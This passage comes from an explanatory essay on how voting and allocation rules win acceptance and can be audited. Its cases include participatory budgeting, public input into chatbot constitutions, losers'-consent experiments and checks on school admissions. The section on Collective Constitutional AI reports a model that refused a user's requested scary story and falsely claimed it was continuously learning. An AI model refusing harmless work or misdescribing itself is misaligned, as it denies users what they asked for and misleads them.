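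The Swiss city of Aarau used Equal Shares in a real vote in 2023 to allocate 50,000 francs among 33 projects. Residents each divided 10 points among at least three projects. Equal Shares funded 17 projects, whereas the greedy rule would have funded seven. Pournaras (2025) reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that residents, including voters who did not win, preferred the new methods and thought them fairer.

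The Aarau evidence is more realistic than the Zurich experiment, but 3,593 people answered the survey before the vote and only 808 the one afterwards. Those who stayed may have been the most enthusiastic. Probably few voters came away with nothing, since about half the projects won and everyone had to support at least three. Some of the apparent acceptance by losers may therefore reflect there being fewer losers than in most votes.

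### Simple rules and detailed ones

Equal Shares is hard to explain and detailed ballots take more effort to fill in, but whether people mind depends on how researchers ask them. The Zurich students voted on the same 24 projects with six different ballots. They found it easiest to tick as many projects as they liked, but they recommended that ballot to cities least, mainly because it didn't let them show their priorities. Their favourites were ranking five projects and dividing 10 points among five. How well a ballot captured their preferences strongly predicted whether they recommended it, while its ease of use made almost no difference.

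*Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an experiment with 1,800 people. Choosing up to five projects took the least time, and people rated it highest for ease and for capturing their preferences.

The results probably conflict mainly because each of Fairstein and colleagues' participants used only one ballot. People who have only ticked boxes may not miss the detail that a tick leaves out, but people who have just ranked five projects notice it. Earlier experiments on explanation styles and on human involvement also found larger differences when people compared options side by side. Most voters see only one ballot, so Fairstein and colleagues' result is the better guide to how they will react to it, while the Zurich result is the better guide to what they would choose if a city asked them to help design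 the vote. The same person can have both reactions. Wellings (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, reports that participants considered cumulative voting, in which each person distributes a number of points, superior to other methods but also said they preferred simpler and less accurate ones.

A detailed ballot is worth the effort only if the detail affects the result. In the Zurich experiment, all the ballot formats except the unlimited one led to much the same winning projects, and the counting rule affected the outcome more. Fairstein and colleagues found that results under the greedy rule varied a good deal with the ballot format and turnout, but that results under Equal Shares were stable. A city could therefore ask residents to tick five projects, count the ticks with Equal Shares, and lose little by keeping the ballot simple.

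Detail about voters' preferences matters more when only one option can win, as in the nine-person example and the COVID votes. A developer that wants a single chatbot policy may therefore have good reason to use a method that records more of it, such as ranked voting or quadratic voting (in which each extra vote for the same option uses more of a voter's credits than the last). But fewer people will be able to follow the count, let alone check it.

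One way to reduce that disadvantage is to explain what happened to people's votes instead of how the algorithm works. Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, tried this in the Swiss city of Winterthur, where 38 residents divided 378,901 francs among 43 of 121 proposed cultural projects. The residents voted individually and also worked in small groups, each of which assessed the proposals against a goal the residents had agreed on. A version of Equal Shares turned both the votes and the assessments into imaginary money. Each funded project then had a "voting receipt" showing how much of its cost the individuals and the groups had covered.

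In the invented town, the library's receipt would show that 60 voters paid €1,000 each. A resident who also wanted the town square could see that her share had gone to the library. She could understand this reason for her loss without learning the algorithm, though she might still think the rule unfair.

A receipt for the chatbot vote would be less reassuring. If C wins, the four people who wanted A get nothing for their votes, because the policy applies to everyone and can't be divided. A developer could come closer to Equal Shares by putting 20 questions about the chatbot to a vote together, under a rule that lets each sizeable group win some of them. The four might then lose on political opinions but get their way on something else they care about. That would help only if the questions mattered about equally to them and the resulting policies made sense together.

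## Public input into how AI systems behave

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let members of the public propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to give the public more say over technology. The exercise resembled the invented chatbot votes described earlier, but with hundreds of proposals instead of three. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes it in enough detail to show how many choices the organisers made between the public's votes and the finished model.

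The chatbot was trained with Constitutional AI, a method that starts from a written list of principles called a constitution. An AI compares pairs of possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns to give responses like the ones picked. Anyone who can change the principles can therefore change how the chatbot behaves.

### From public statements to a trained model

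A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who said they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT have never discussed it, so the filter probably also excluded many of that 58 percent. One could object that chatbots also affect the people it excluded.

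Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

The researchers then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults, statements too garbled to understand, and requests that this kind of training could not fulfil. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. The participant who wrote it might reply that the organisers had asked how an AI should behave, not what their training method could do. The reason for removing it is also out of date, because AI agents can now send messages.

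The researchers chose among the remaining statements using a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score is the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, so a statement can score low even if most participants agreed with it, when few people in one of the groups did.

| | Group 1 (80 people) | Group 2 (20 people) | Everyone | Score |
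|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95% agree | 70% agree | 90% agree | 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67 |
| Statement Y | 86% agree | 86% agree | 86% agree | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |

The cut-off in the real exercise was 0.723, so Y would have entered the constitution and X would not, although more people agreed with X. The rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one. Members of the large group could reasonably ask why the doubts of six people in the other group should block a statement that 90 of the 100 support. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree", so a statement can also fail because people were unsure about it.

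The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's own constitution, in which they counted 95 distinct ideas. They accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well, because their training method had worked with a constitution of that length. But this meant that the length of a company document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

Chance probably also determined which side of the cut-off some statements fell on. The 275 statements received at most about 139 votes each on average. If half came from each group and 85 percent of each group truly agreed, random variation in who voted would typically move a statement's score by about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, close to the cut-off.

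The rule tended to exclude statements that divided the groups. One such statement would have had the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another would have had it put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both themselves as starting examples. Dropping both left the conflict between them unresolved. The chatbot still has to respond when a user asks about compulsory vaccination, and its answer then depends on the rest of its training, which the company controls.

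Selecting for agreement also makes it hard to tell how people would react to losing. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and hope this makes any group less likely to reject the result, but their selection rule leaves out most of the questions that would have produced losers. The researchers acknowledge that agreement on a broad phrase can also hide disagreement about what it requires. For example, nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be respectful, even if they disagree about whether it should correct a user's religious beliefs.

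Next, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which produced 75 principles. The rewording turned prohibitions into comparisons. For example, the statement that AI should never control humans became an instruction to prefer the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". Merging also removed some content. One participant wanted the AI to show concern for everyone, keep its opinions to itself and stick to facts, but the merged version kept only the preference for facts over opinion.

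Merging statements also removed information about how often people had raised a concern. Ten statements about objectivity became four, whereas Anthropic's own constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. The researchers reasoned that repetition was a poor guide to importance because participants had not seen everything others had submitted.

Anthropic trained two versions of a model that differed only in their constitution, with one using the public constitution and the other using Anthropic's own. Both versions learned from the same human feedback and test prompts, so the public controlled one of several inputs to training. Nobody ranked the principles, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between them. For example, one principle favours responses that follow the conversation "without filter", while another rejects responses that help with unlawful acts.

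### What participants might think of the result

The version with the public constitution showed less social bias than the version with Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories tested, and did about as well in mathematics and language. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the public version followed its principles, but some of its responses differed in ways that matched the differences between the two constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence shows the landing was real, while the version with Anthropic's constitution declined to take a view.

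Other responses might have surprised the people who voted. One public principle is to choose the "least scary" response, and the model refused to tell a scary story to a user who had asked for one. Another is to favour responses that show signs of learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied "Absolutely!" and said it was continuously learning, while the other version correctly said that it did not learn from new experiences. The model's false answer fits badly with the several public principles about truthfulness. Participants had voted on short phrases without seeing how a model might apply them, and someone who agreed that AI should not be scary may have been thinking of threats rather than ghost stories. Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples of behaviour in future exercises.

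Anthropic and its partner did not go back to the participants to ask whether the constitution seemed fair or whether Anthropic had the right to adopt it. The exercise shows that public input can change a model, but it provides no evidence about perceived legitimacy. They did publish the anonymised input and the code they used to make the constitution, so outsiders can repeat part of the selection.

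OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project asked people to judge behaviour instead of principles. More than 1,000 people in different countries ranked possible responses to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Ranking responses lets people see what they are endorsing, but OpenAI decided which disagreements would lead it to change the document. The main finding was that people largely agreed with the Model Spec. This agreement is closer to outcome favourability than to perceived legitimacy, because people can like a company's rules without believing that the company is entitled to set them.

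### Votes and tokens

Researchers outside the companies have asked participants what they think of the process. In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues tested four ways of voting with 183 people. Half lived in the United States and half in countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. The researchers focused on people with visual impairments and people from the Global South, whom AI developers seldom consult.

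Participants considered what an image generator should do with a vague request. They saw a picture made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO", talked to a chatbot about stereotypes, and could discuss the issue in a forum. They then voted on four options: leave the model unchanged, use more information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or have users add tags to their requests.

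The researchers randomly assigned each person to ranked or quadratic voting, and to a group with equal or unequal voting power. In the unequal groups, a fifth of the voters held four-fifths of the tokens, supposedly as a reward for joining early, so each of them had 16 times as many tokens as each of the other voters. Quadratic voting reduces this advantage. One vote for an option takes one token, two votes take four, and four votes take 16, so someone with 16 times the tokens can cast only four times as many votes for their favourite option.

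Sharma and colleagues report that combining quadratic voting with equal tokens performed best overall as a democratic process. People who used quadratic voting rated their method 0.39 points fairer on a five-point scale than those who used ranked voting. Equal tokens also raised ratings of the process as an election by 0.28 points, and people in the equal-token groups were much less worried that the distribution of power would produce unexpected results.

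Not every rating favoured quadratic voting, which scored about 0.2 points lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties. The rating questions came from V-Dem, a project that measures democracy in whole countries, and some suit an image generator poorly. For example, it is unclear what participants had in mind when they rated "judicial constraints on the executive". The researchers also tested more than 20 ratings, so about one would probably look significant by chance.

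Participants rated the exercise highly, giving it 6.23 out of 7 for being enjoyable or meaningful and 5.80 for whether they would trust the process to reflect public consensus. Some doubted what would happen next. One wrote, "I am skeptical though that developers will do the right thing". People who trusted OpenAI to act when its AI caused problems also tended to see more of the rule of law in the voting process (a correlation of 0.33), so how people judge a consultation may depend partly on what they think of the company behind it.

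Sharma and colleagues compared voting methods but did not compare winners with losers, so the high average ratings could come mostly from people who were happy with the result.

### When every decision goes against the participant

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a collective decision when they wanted a different result. Democracies depend on it because a government cannot easily force half the country to respect an election. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied it in *AI and Collective Decisions* by ensuring that every participant got a result they had not wanted.

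The 181 participants were Americans with at least a year of work experience, recruited online to include liberals, moderates and conservatives. They voted on three workplace policies: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong priority for domestic applicants over foreign ones. None of the votes concerned how AI should behave. After each vote, participants learned that the decision had gone the other way.

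The experiment had a 2 by 2 design, with between 42 and 48 people in each group. About half the participants had earlier spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives, their work and the three topics. Separately, about half saw a map of other people's views before they learned the result. Each figure on the map stood for someone who had done the interview. An AI had read the transcript and predicted how strongly that person would support the policy, and the figure's position showed the prediction. (The predictions matched the side people had actually taken 82 percent of the time.)

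Participants who saw the map had to open three profiles, one each from people with low, medium and high support. Each profile included a short biography and recordings of the person describing relevant experiences. On average, they explored four profiles and listened to six minutes of audio. Participants who did not see the map got only the decision and a brief justification.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how the groups differed from people who had neither the interview nor the map. The last column is the sum of the two separate effects and their estimated interaction.

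| Rating | Map only | Interview only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Understanding of the decisions | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The map clearly raised trust and understanding. Its effect on willingness to comply was about half as large as its effect on trust and fell just short of statistical significance. This fits the earlier finding that changing a procedure affects perceived fairness more than acceptance. People who saw the map also respected others more and thought they were more rational, but did not change their own positions on the policies. So the extra trust doesn't seem to have come from persuading people that the decisions were right.

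The interview made people feel heard but had no clear effect on the other three ratings. It also seems to have weakened the map's effect on trust. The map raised trust by 0.71 among people who had not been interviewed, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and took defeat harder, which resembles Folger's frustration effect. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

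It is also unclear which part of the map mattered, because the map combined the distribution of support, the life stories and the voices. The comparison groups saw so little that almost any information might have helped. In a follow-up interview, one participant who had seen neither the map nor the AI interviewer said that even a percentage would have made the result more believable.

### Trust without an honest count

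Participants who trusted the process were mistaken about how it worked. The researchers had fixed every decision to go against the participant and then selected profiles to match. For the minimum wage proposal, supporters saw profiles with predicted support averaging about 41 out of 100 and were told it had failed, while opponents saw profiles averaging about 63 and were told it had passed.

Fulay and colleagues had a good reason not to use an honest count, since they wanted to study people who lose and a real vote was unlikely to go against every participant. But it means that perceived legitimacy rose without an honest count. On a seven-point scale, the map increased agreement with "I trust the legitimacy of the votes" by about 1.5 points. It also increased people's belief that they understood how the decisions were made by 1.1 points, although the decisions were not made the way they believed.

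The deception probably worked because the profiles were real. The researchers could have altered people's predicted support, but they expected participants to notice if someone who spoke passionately for a higher minimum wage appeared among its opponents. Instead, they selected which profiles to show, so each one was believable and only the total was misleading. One participant suspected that the percentages were invented, then felt reassured after hearing their own recording. That participant could tell from the recording that they had been included, but not whether the organisers had represented everyone else in the right proportions.

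A developer could build the same kind of map for a chatbot policy. It might help users whose preferred policy lost to understand why others disagreed with them, though a dishonest map could earn the same trust. The experiment doesn't show whether people would react as strongly to a rule about AI, a subject on which they may have less personal experience to share than on wages and hiring.

### Hearing that the process was fair

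Public consultation has a longer history with national constitutions than with chatbots. Researchers have found that public input seldom changes a constitution's text much, so it is puzzling that politicians and scholars expect participation to make a constitution legitimate. In *A Fair Process Matters*, Hirschl and Hudson tested two possible explanations: that people value taking part whatever the outcome, or that the public, including those who never took part, supports a constitution because the process looks fair.

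In one experiment, people in Australia, Ireland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom read five articles of an imaginary constitution, on subjects from the right to life to the powers of an ombudsperson. Some said which way they wanted each article to change. Later, they saw a revised text that followed all their wishes, reversed them all, or was changed at random. Both stages were completed by 1,150 people.

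Taking part had little effect on support for the constitution, even when the drafters appeared to do everything a participant had asked. Describing how the drafters were using public feedback made no significant difference either. Some evidence suggested that support was lower among people who saw a random mix of wins and losses, perhaps because the wins made the losses more noticeable.

In the experiment, people whose wishes had all been followed were less likely to say that the text included their views than people in the control group, who had not stated a preference on each article. Many may have forgotten what they asked for. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about how people react when they know that an authority listened.

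The other experiment used a complete constitution of nearly 8,000 words, based on a draft that Iceland had crowdsourced in 2011. Participants in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States read it, then read a lightly revised version three weeks later, and 1,299 finished both stages. None of the revisions were based on what participants had written. Commenting on the text did not generally raise support, and it lowered support among Americans. But people who had not commented became more supportive when they read a summary of other people's comments and an account of how carefully the drafters had handled them.

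So in one experiment, signs of a fair process mattered more than taking part, and in the other, neither mattered much. Hirschl and Hudson suggest that people notice their losses more easily in five short articles than in a long document. If so, describing a fair process might add more to the perceived legitimacy of a constitution of 75 principles, where few participants could trace their own contribution, than to that of a single vote on whether a chatbot should give political opinions.

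The successful description also had little substance. The researchers never claimed that the comments had changed the text, but readers could easily have assumed they had. As with the map of workplace opinions, support rose because the process seemed fair, even though people had no corresponding influence.

Evidence from real constitutions is mixed on whether public participation increases legitimacy. Hirschl and Hudson cite a study of Uganda in which participation did not make people see the constitution as more legitimate, and one of Tunisia in which participants were more supportive than other citizens, though they may have been more favourable to begin with. Japan and Germany adopted their post-war constitutions without public participation, and both constitutions now have wide support, so a rule can also gain legitimacy from years of working well.

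### Whether counting preferences is enough

Some critics argue that adding up people's preferences does not make a rule legitimate, however accurate the count. One of Fulay and colleagues' participants, who had read that a proposal passed because most people supported it, said, "That's not a reason," and wanted to know whether the policy would be good for business. The losers can learn from a count that they are outnumbered, but not that the other side has better arguments. Other participants were content with majority rule. A developer could partly meet the critics' objection by publishing the main arguments on each side along with the totals.

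A harder problem is who gave the developer the authority to hold the vote. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that principles for AI should come from a process that gives no one an arbitrary advantage, so that people might accept results they disagree with. They present their method as an attempt at this, because every participant could vote and submit statements on equal terms. But equality among participants did not limit the organisers, who chose the population, removed most of the statements, set the cut-off and decided what to do with the model.

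In a national election, the law sets the rules beforehand, the result binds the government, and the losers can try again in a few years. A company could imitate much of this by publishing its rules before the vote, committing itself to the result and setting a date for the next vote, but it would still have chosen the rules itself. Huang and colleagues write that they do not take lightly the possibility of invoking democratic legitimacy to justify a model's principles, and they avoid claiming that their participants represent the will of the American public.

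Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to what people prefer. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but when they rate individual responses they often reward flattery and confident errors. A fair procedure could also select bad values if enough participants hold them. Kazeev and Phan therefore propose, as a fixed minimum standard, that AI should be competent while remaining accurate, honest and lawful, and that people's differing values should shape its behaviour only within those limits.

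Kazeev and Phan's argument for a minimum standard is stronger against learning from people's ratings than against asking them for principles. When Anthropic's participants voted on general statements, they endorsed truthfulness, accuracy and obedience to the law, which are close to the standard Kazeev and Phan want to impose. Kazeev and Phan could answer that this agreement was fortunate and that a different population might have voted otherwise. But someone has to write the minimum standard and decide what counts as honest or lawful in difficult cases. If the public has no part in that, the developer or a government will decide, and people who dislike the result will still ask who gave the developer or government the right to do so.

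## Believing that the rule was applied as announced

People who accept a developer's right to hold a vote may still doubt that the developer counted the votes honestly. Believing that a rule is fair is separate from believing that the operator followed it. When five parents said how many points the nursery formula should give for low income, their median answer was 30 and the mean was 40. Suppose the city promises to use the median but announces 40. Parents who don't learn of the switch may believe that the city used the median, whether they think the median is a fair rule or a foolish one.

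If parents dislike the median, the city can justify it or choose another rule, but justification won't help parents who suspect that the city ignored the median. They need evidence of what the city did with their answers.

Such suspicions are sometimes correct. *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) describes an inspector's audit of more than 18,200 elementary school admissions in Chicago. Nearly 6,900 of them failed the audit. Missing paperwork may explain some of the failures, but some principals did not know the rules and others broke them. One principal improperly admitted her own four children. In Boston, an error in 2020 kept many students from applying to the city's selective exam schools. A student's tutor discovered the error, not the school district's own audit.

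### Judging honesty by treatment

Parents can seldom inspect an authority's records, so they have to judge its honesty in some other way. In 1998 the psychologists Kees van den Bos, Henk Wilke and Allan Lind used fairness heuristic theory to explain how people make such judgments. According to the theory, people who don't know whether they can trust an authority use a heuristic, or mental shortcut, and judge its trustworthiness by something they can observe, such as whether it let them speak. Fair treatment should therefore matter most to people who know least about the authority.

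The shortcut works well if authorities that treat people fairly also tend to be honest, but participants in the rigged workplace votes came to trust a count that never took place.

Good treatment may not help an authority that people already think is biased. Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, asked 128 Swedish students to imagine working in the Blue department of a company. A manager from the Red department would give a desirable post either to them or to a Red colleague. Some students read that this manager often favoured the Red department, and others read that the manager never did. The study also varied whether the candidates could argue their case and who got the post.

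Having a say affected students' acceptance of the decision only when the manager had a reputation for being unbiased. A second experiment found the same pattern for people's intentions to protest. There was also some evidence that the outcome mattered more when the manager had a reputation for bias. The first experiment had only about 16 students in each of its eight conditions, so its estimates are rough.

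Fairness heuristic theory explains half of this result. Students who already knew that the manager was biased didn't need to infer it from how the manager treated them. But students who knew the manager was unbiased also had little to infer, and they did respond to having a say. Perhaps people who know that a manager doesn't favour a department are still unsure whether the manager will listen to them. If the result applies to AI companies, consultation will do least to reassure users who already distrust the company, who are probably also the most likely to suspect a false count.

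### Proving that a count was wrong

Grigoryan and Möller study how much people can find out by sharing what they know. Each participant knows their own input and result. A group detects a departure from the announced rule if no inputs from everyone else could have produced its members' results under that rule.

The auditability index is the size of the group needed to expose the departure that is hardest to detect. For a rule φ and a set of inputs θ, it is

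index = max over ω ≠ φ(θ) of [ min |I| such that group I detects ω ]

Here ω is any wrong result and |I| is the number of people in the group. Each wrong result has a smallest group that could expose it, and the index is the size of the largest of these groups. The worst-case index is the highest index across all sets of inputs, so a high number means errors and fraud are hard to prove.

Suppose 101 people vote by secret ballot on whether a chatbot should give political opinions. Sixty vote yes and 41 vote no, but the company declares that "no" won. If 50 yes voters pool what they know, they can't prove that the company is wrong, because the other 51 people might all have voted no. Fifty-one yes voters can prove it, so the index is 51. For any odd number of voters N, the index is (N + 1)/2.

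Grigoryan and Möller prove that no other rule for choosing between two options does as well, if it treats all voters alike. For example, if a change needs 68 of the 101 votes and gets exactly 68, but the company says it failed, all 68 supporters have to come forward to prove the company wrong. If the rule lets any one person block a change, a person whose veto was ignored can prove it alone. But if the company claims that somebody used a veto and nobody did, all 101 people have to compare their votes to show that.

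In a vote by 10,001 users, 5,001 would have to pool their votes, and most of them would have no way to find one another. They would also need to show how they had voted, which a secret ballot may make impossible.

The index sets a demanding standard, however, because it requires certainty. If 80 percent of the 10,001 users voted yes, a random sample of 100 would contain about 80 yes voters. If "no" had won, the chance of finding that many would be less than one in a billion. But the users who complain online are not a random sample, and people who lost have a reason to lie about their votes.

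Election officials can avoid these problems by sampling ballots instead of voters. Stark's *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* defines a risk-limiting audit as one that has a fixed minimum probability of correcting a wrong result and never changes a correct one. With a risk limit of 5 percent, the audit corrects a wrong result at least 95 percent of the time. In one efficient version, people read randomly selected ballots and compare them with the voting system's record of the same ballots. This requires a trustworthy paper trail, which an online poll usually lacks.

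### Receipts for voters

An online poll can instead let voters check their own ballots. The company gives each voter a private code and publishes every vote beside its code. A voter can look up her code to see whether the company recorded her vote correctly, and anyone can add up the published votes.

Suppose the company alters m ballots, and each voter independently has a probability q of checking. Each altered ballot goes unnoticed with probability 1 − q, so the chance that at least one voter discovers the fraud is

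1 − (1 − q)^m

If 5 percent of voters check and the company alters 60 ballots, the chance that at least one altered ballot is checked is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. A small minority of careful voters can therefore protect everyone else, but how well depends on how close the vote was. The table assumes 10,000 voters, 5 percent of whom check, and a company that switches just enough ballots to reverse the result.

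| True result | Ballots the company has to switch | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|---|
| 5,500 to 4,500 | 501 | Almost 100% |
| 5,059 to 4,941 | 60 | 95% |
| 5,005 to 4,995 | 6 | 26% |

If only 1 percent check, the figure in the middle row falls to 45 percent.

The formula assumes that the company can't predict who will check. A company that knows which users never returned to its website after voting could alter only their ballots and almost certainly escape detection. A single complaint also proves little, because the voter may have misremembered her vote or be lying about it. The company could give her a receipt that proves how she voted, but she could then use it to sell her vote.

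Receipts don't reveal fake ballots. In the middle row, the company could leave every real ballot unchanged and add 119 fake ones for the losing side, which would win 5,060 to 5,059. Every voter who checked would find her vote recorded correctly. The same problem arose in the rigged workplace votes, where one suspicious participant felt reassured after hearing their own recording.

Catching fake ballots requires checking who was entitled to vote and who did. *Publicly auditable privacy-preserving electoral rolls* (2024) proposes a protocol for public elections that lets eligible voters confirm that they are on the roll and lets political parties and auditors test the roll statistically. The audit can also detect ballot stuffing on polling day, and no one sees the whole roll. A developer that polls its users would first need to decide who counts as a voter, which is difficult if one person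 can open several accounts.

Cryptographic protocols can make a process more transparent without reducing participants' privacy, but Grigoryan and Möller developed their theory for cases where these protocols are unavailable or impractical.

### Checking who got a place

Some allocation rules are much easier to check than a vote. If the city promises its 30 nursery places to the 30 highest-scoring families but admits anyone else, at least one refused family must have outscored an admitted one. Those two families can prove the error by comparing their letters, so the index is 2.

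Reserving places for a particular group makes errors harder to prove. Suppose the city reserves 10 of the 30 places for low-income families. It could first give the reserved places to the 10 highest-scoring low-income families, then give the 20 open places to the highest-scoring families that remain. Or it could fill the 20 open places first, then give the reserved places to the highest-scoring low-income families still waiting.

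| Rule | Families needed to prove the hardest error |
|---|---|
| No reserved places | 2 |
| Reserved places first | 12 |
| Open places first | At least 21 |

These figures follow from Grigoryan and Möller's formulas. When the city fills the reserved places first, a better-off family may lose to a lower-scoring low-income family only if the low-income family got one of the 10 reserved places. To prove an error, the better-off family may have to find 11 low-income families that got in, including at least one it outscored. When the city fills the open places first, the hardest error to prove may be that a better-off family wrongly got an open place. Proving this can require that family's score and the scores of 20 families that outscored it.

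Errors can be harder still to prove when families rank several nurseries. Under a rule called deferred acceptance, each family applies to its first choice, and each nursery provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority. Rejected families then apply to their next choice, where they can displace families the nursery had kept. This continues until there are no more rejections.

Suppose three nurseries have one place each. The North nursery gives priority to the Browns, then the Clarks, then the Adamses. The South nursery uses the reverse order.

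| Family | First choice | Second choice | Correct place | Place the city announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | North | South | North | South |
| Brown | South | North | South | North |
| Clark | West | North | West | West |

No two families want the same nursery, so each should get its first choice. When the Adamses and Browns compare letters, they find that both would like to swap, which looks like proof of an error.

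But the city's result would be correct if the Clarks had put North first and West second. The Clarks would have displaced the Adamses at North, the Adamses would have displaced the Browns at South, and the Browns would have displaced the Clarks at North, sending the Clarks to West. The Adamses and Browns can rule this out only by asking the Clarks. In a city with 1,000 families, any of the other 998 might have set off a similar chain, so proving the error can require information from all 1,000.

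Under immediate acceptance, an older rule, a nursery's decisions in each round are final. The Browns could not have got North as their second choice when the Adamses had put it first, so the two families can prove the error themselves. *Auditability in School Choice* (2024), also by Grigoryan and Möller, reports that two applicants are enough to prove an error when applicants choose in a fixed order, too.

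The difference also affects outside auditors. If an auditor sees a random half of the records, the chance of seeing both families' records needed to expose an error under immediate acceptance is about 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. Under deferred acceptance, a single missing record can prevent the auditor from proving an error. Cities such as Boston and New York use deferred acceptance anyway, partly because it gives parents no reason to misstate their preferences.

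### Published cut-offs

Authorities can make results easier to check by publishing the lowest score that got a place at each school. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) describes how this works for high schools in China, many of which reserve places for students from particular middle schools. Policymakers there favour procedures that fill places in stages, even though these may be unfair and may reward strategic applications, because students can compare their scores with the cut-off for each stage and see whether they got the best place they qualified for.

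Hakimov and Raghavan (2026), in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, distinguish two doubts a student might have. The "verifiability problem" is whether the authority worked out her place correctly. The "transparency problem" is whether it used the promised procedure.

The example of the three nurseries shows why cut-offs alone don't solve the transparency problem. After the city's error, the Browns hold the only place at North, so their score is the cut-off there. The Adamses see that they scored lower and conclude that the city was right to refuse them. The Browns conclude the same about their refusal at South. Every family's check succeeds even though the city didn't follow the rule.

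Hakimov and Raghavan prove that authorities can solve the transparency problem by combining cut-offs with a procedure that asks students about one school at a time. Students then learn from the responses they get during the procedure as well as from the final cut-offs. According to Hakimov's summary of the research, even a corrupt authority could not switch to another procedure or publish false information without being detected.

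The researchers also ran a laboratory experiment, because their proof showed only that students could detect a departure, not that they would. The experiment compared several ways of carrying out deferred acceptance and measured how well participants could use the feedback to check their own places. The results strongly supported both cut-offs and one-school-at-a-time procedures.

This evidence shows that people can check the result, but it doesn't show what they believe. Being able to check her place may make a student trust the authority more, or it may make no difference because she never doubted it. Laboratory participants also check because they are asked to, whereas a parent has to find the cut-offs and make the effort to compare them. The formula for altered ballots shows how much the chance of detecting a change depends on how many people check.

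People may also feel reassured by a check they never use. In Avery's experiment on voice, students saw a procedure as fairer when they had the opportunity to speak, whether or not they spoke. If the same is true of checking, a city could gain residents' trust by publishing cut-offs that hardly anyone looks at, and errors would still go unnoticed.

### Being told that someone else checks

Authorities often offer assurances instead of a way to check. They announce that a computer made the decision, that they have assessed its impact, or that an auditor reviews it. Martin and Waldman (2022) tested several such statements in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, using nine online surveys of 384 to 538 Americans each. Respondents read 20 to 30 very short stories about algorithms that chose advertisements, songs or job applicants, removed videos, or decided insurance claims. After each story,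 they rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to +100.

The table compares four arrangements with a simple notice that a computer program had made the decision.

| Arrangement | Story gives no outcome | Story gives a good or bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right of appeal | +4.5 | +8.3 |
| Annual independent audit | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| Professional who oversees the decision | −6.5 | −0.4 (not significant) |
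| Impact assessment | −6.6 | −4.6 |

Only the right of appeal did better than the notice in both surveys. The impact assessment did worse than the notice in both, even though it requires more of a company. Perhaps people took the assessment as a sign that the system was risky, or as a formality that served the company.

The surveys do not clearly show that the notice itself helped. When the stories gave no outcome, legitimacy averaged 25.5 in a survey that mentioned no arrangement and 18.6 in one that mentioned a notice or one of the four other arrangements. When the stories gave an outcome, it averaged 14.1 without an arrangement and 19.3 with one. Different people answered each survey, so these comparisons are less reliable than those in the table.

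Appeals mattered most after bad outcomes. Decisions with bad outcomes averaged −4.1 when the story mentioned no arrangement and 17.9 when it mentioned an appeal, though these two averages also come from different surveys. Decisions with good outcomes averaged 33.2 with no arrangement and 35.8 with an appeal.

The factors the algorithm used affected perceived legitimacy far more than any assurance did. In another survey, perceived legitimacy was 35 points lower if the decision turned out to depend partly on the day of the week rather than on the person's online activity, and 47 points lower if it depended on race. When the stories revealed such factors, none of the four arrangements differed significantly from a notice. An authority may therefore gain little legitimacy by announcing a safeguard and lose a great deal if someone discovers that it used a factor people object to.

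All these statements were presented without evidence. Respondents read that an outside firm carried out an annual audit, but they were not told what it had found or whether anyone could read its report. In the hiring experiment, where job seekers compared whole systems, a bias audit also had the smallest effect (0.068). Neither study shows how people would react to an audit whose evidence was published.

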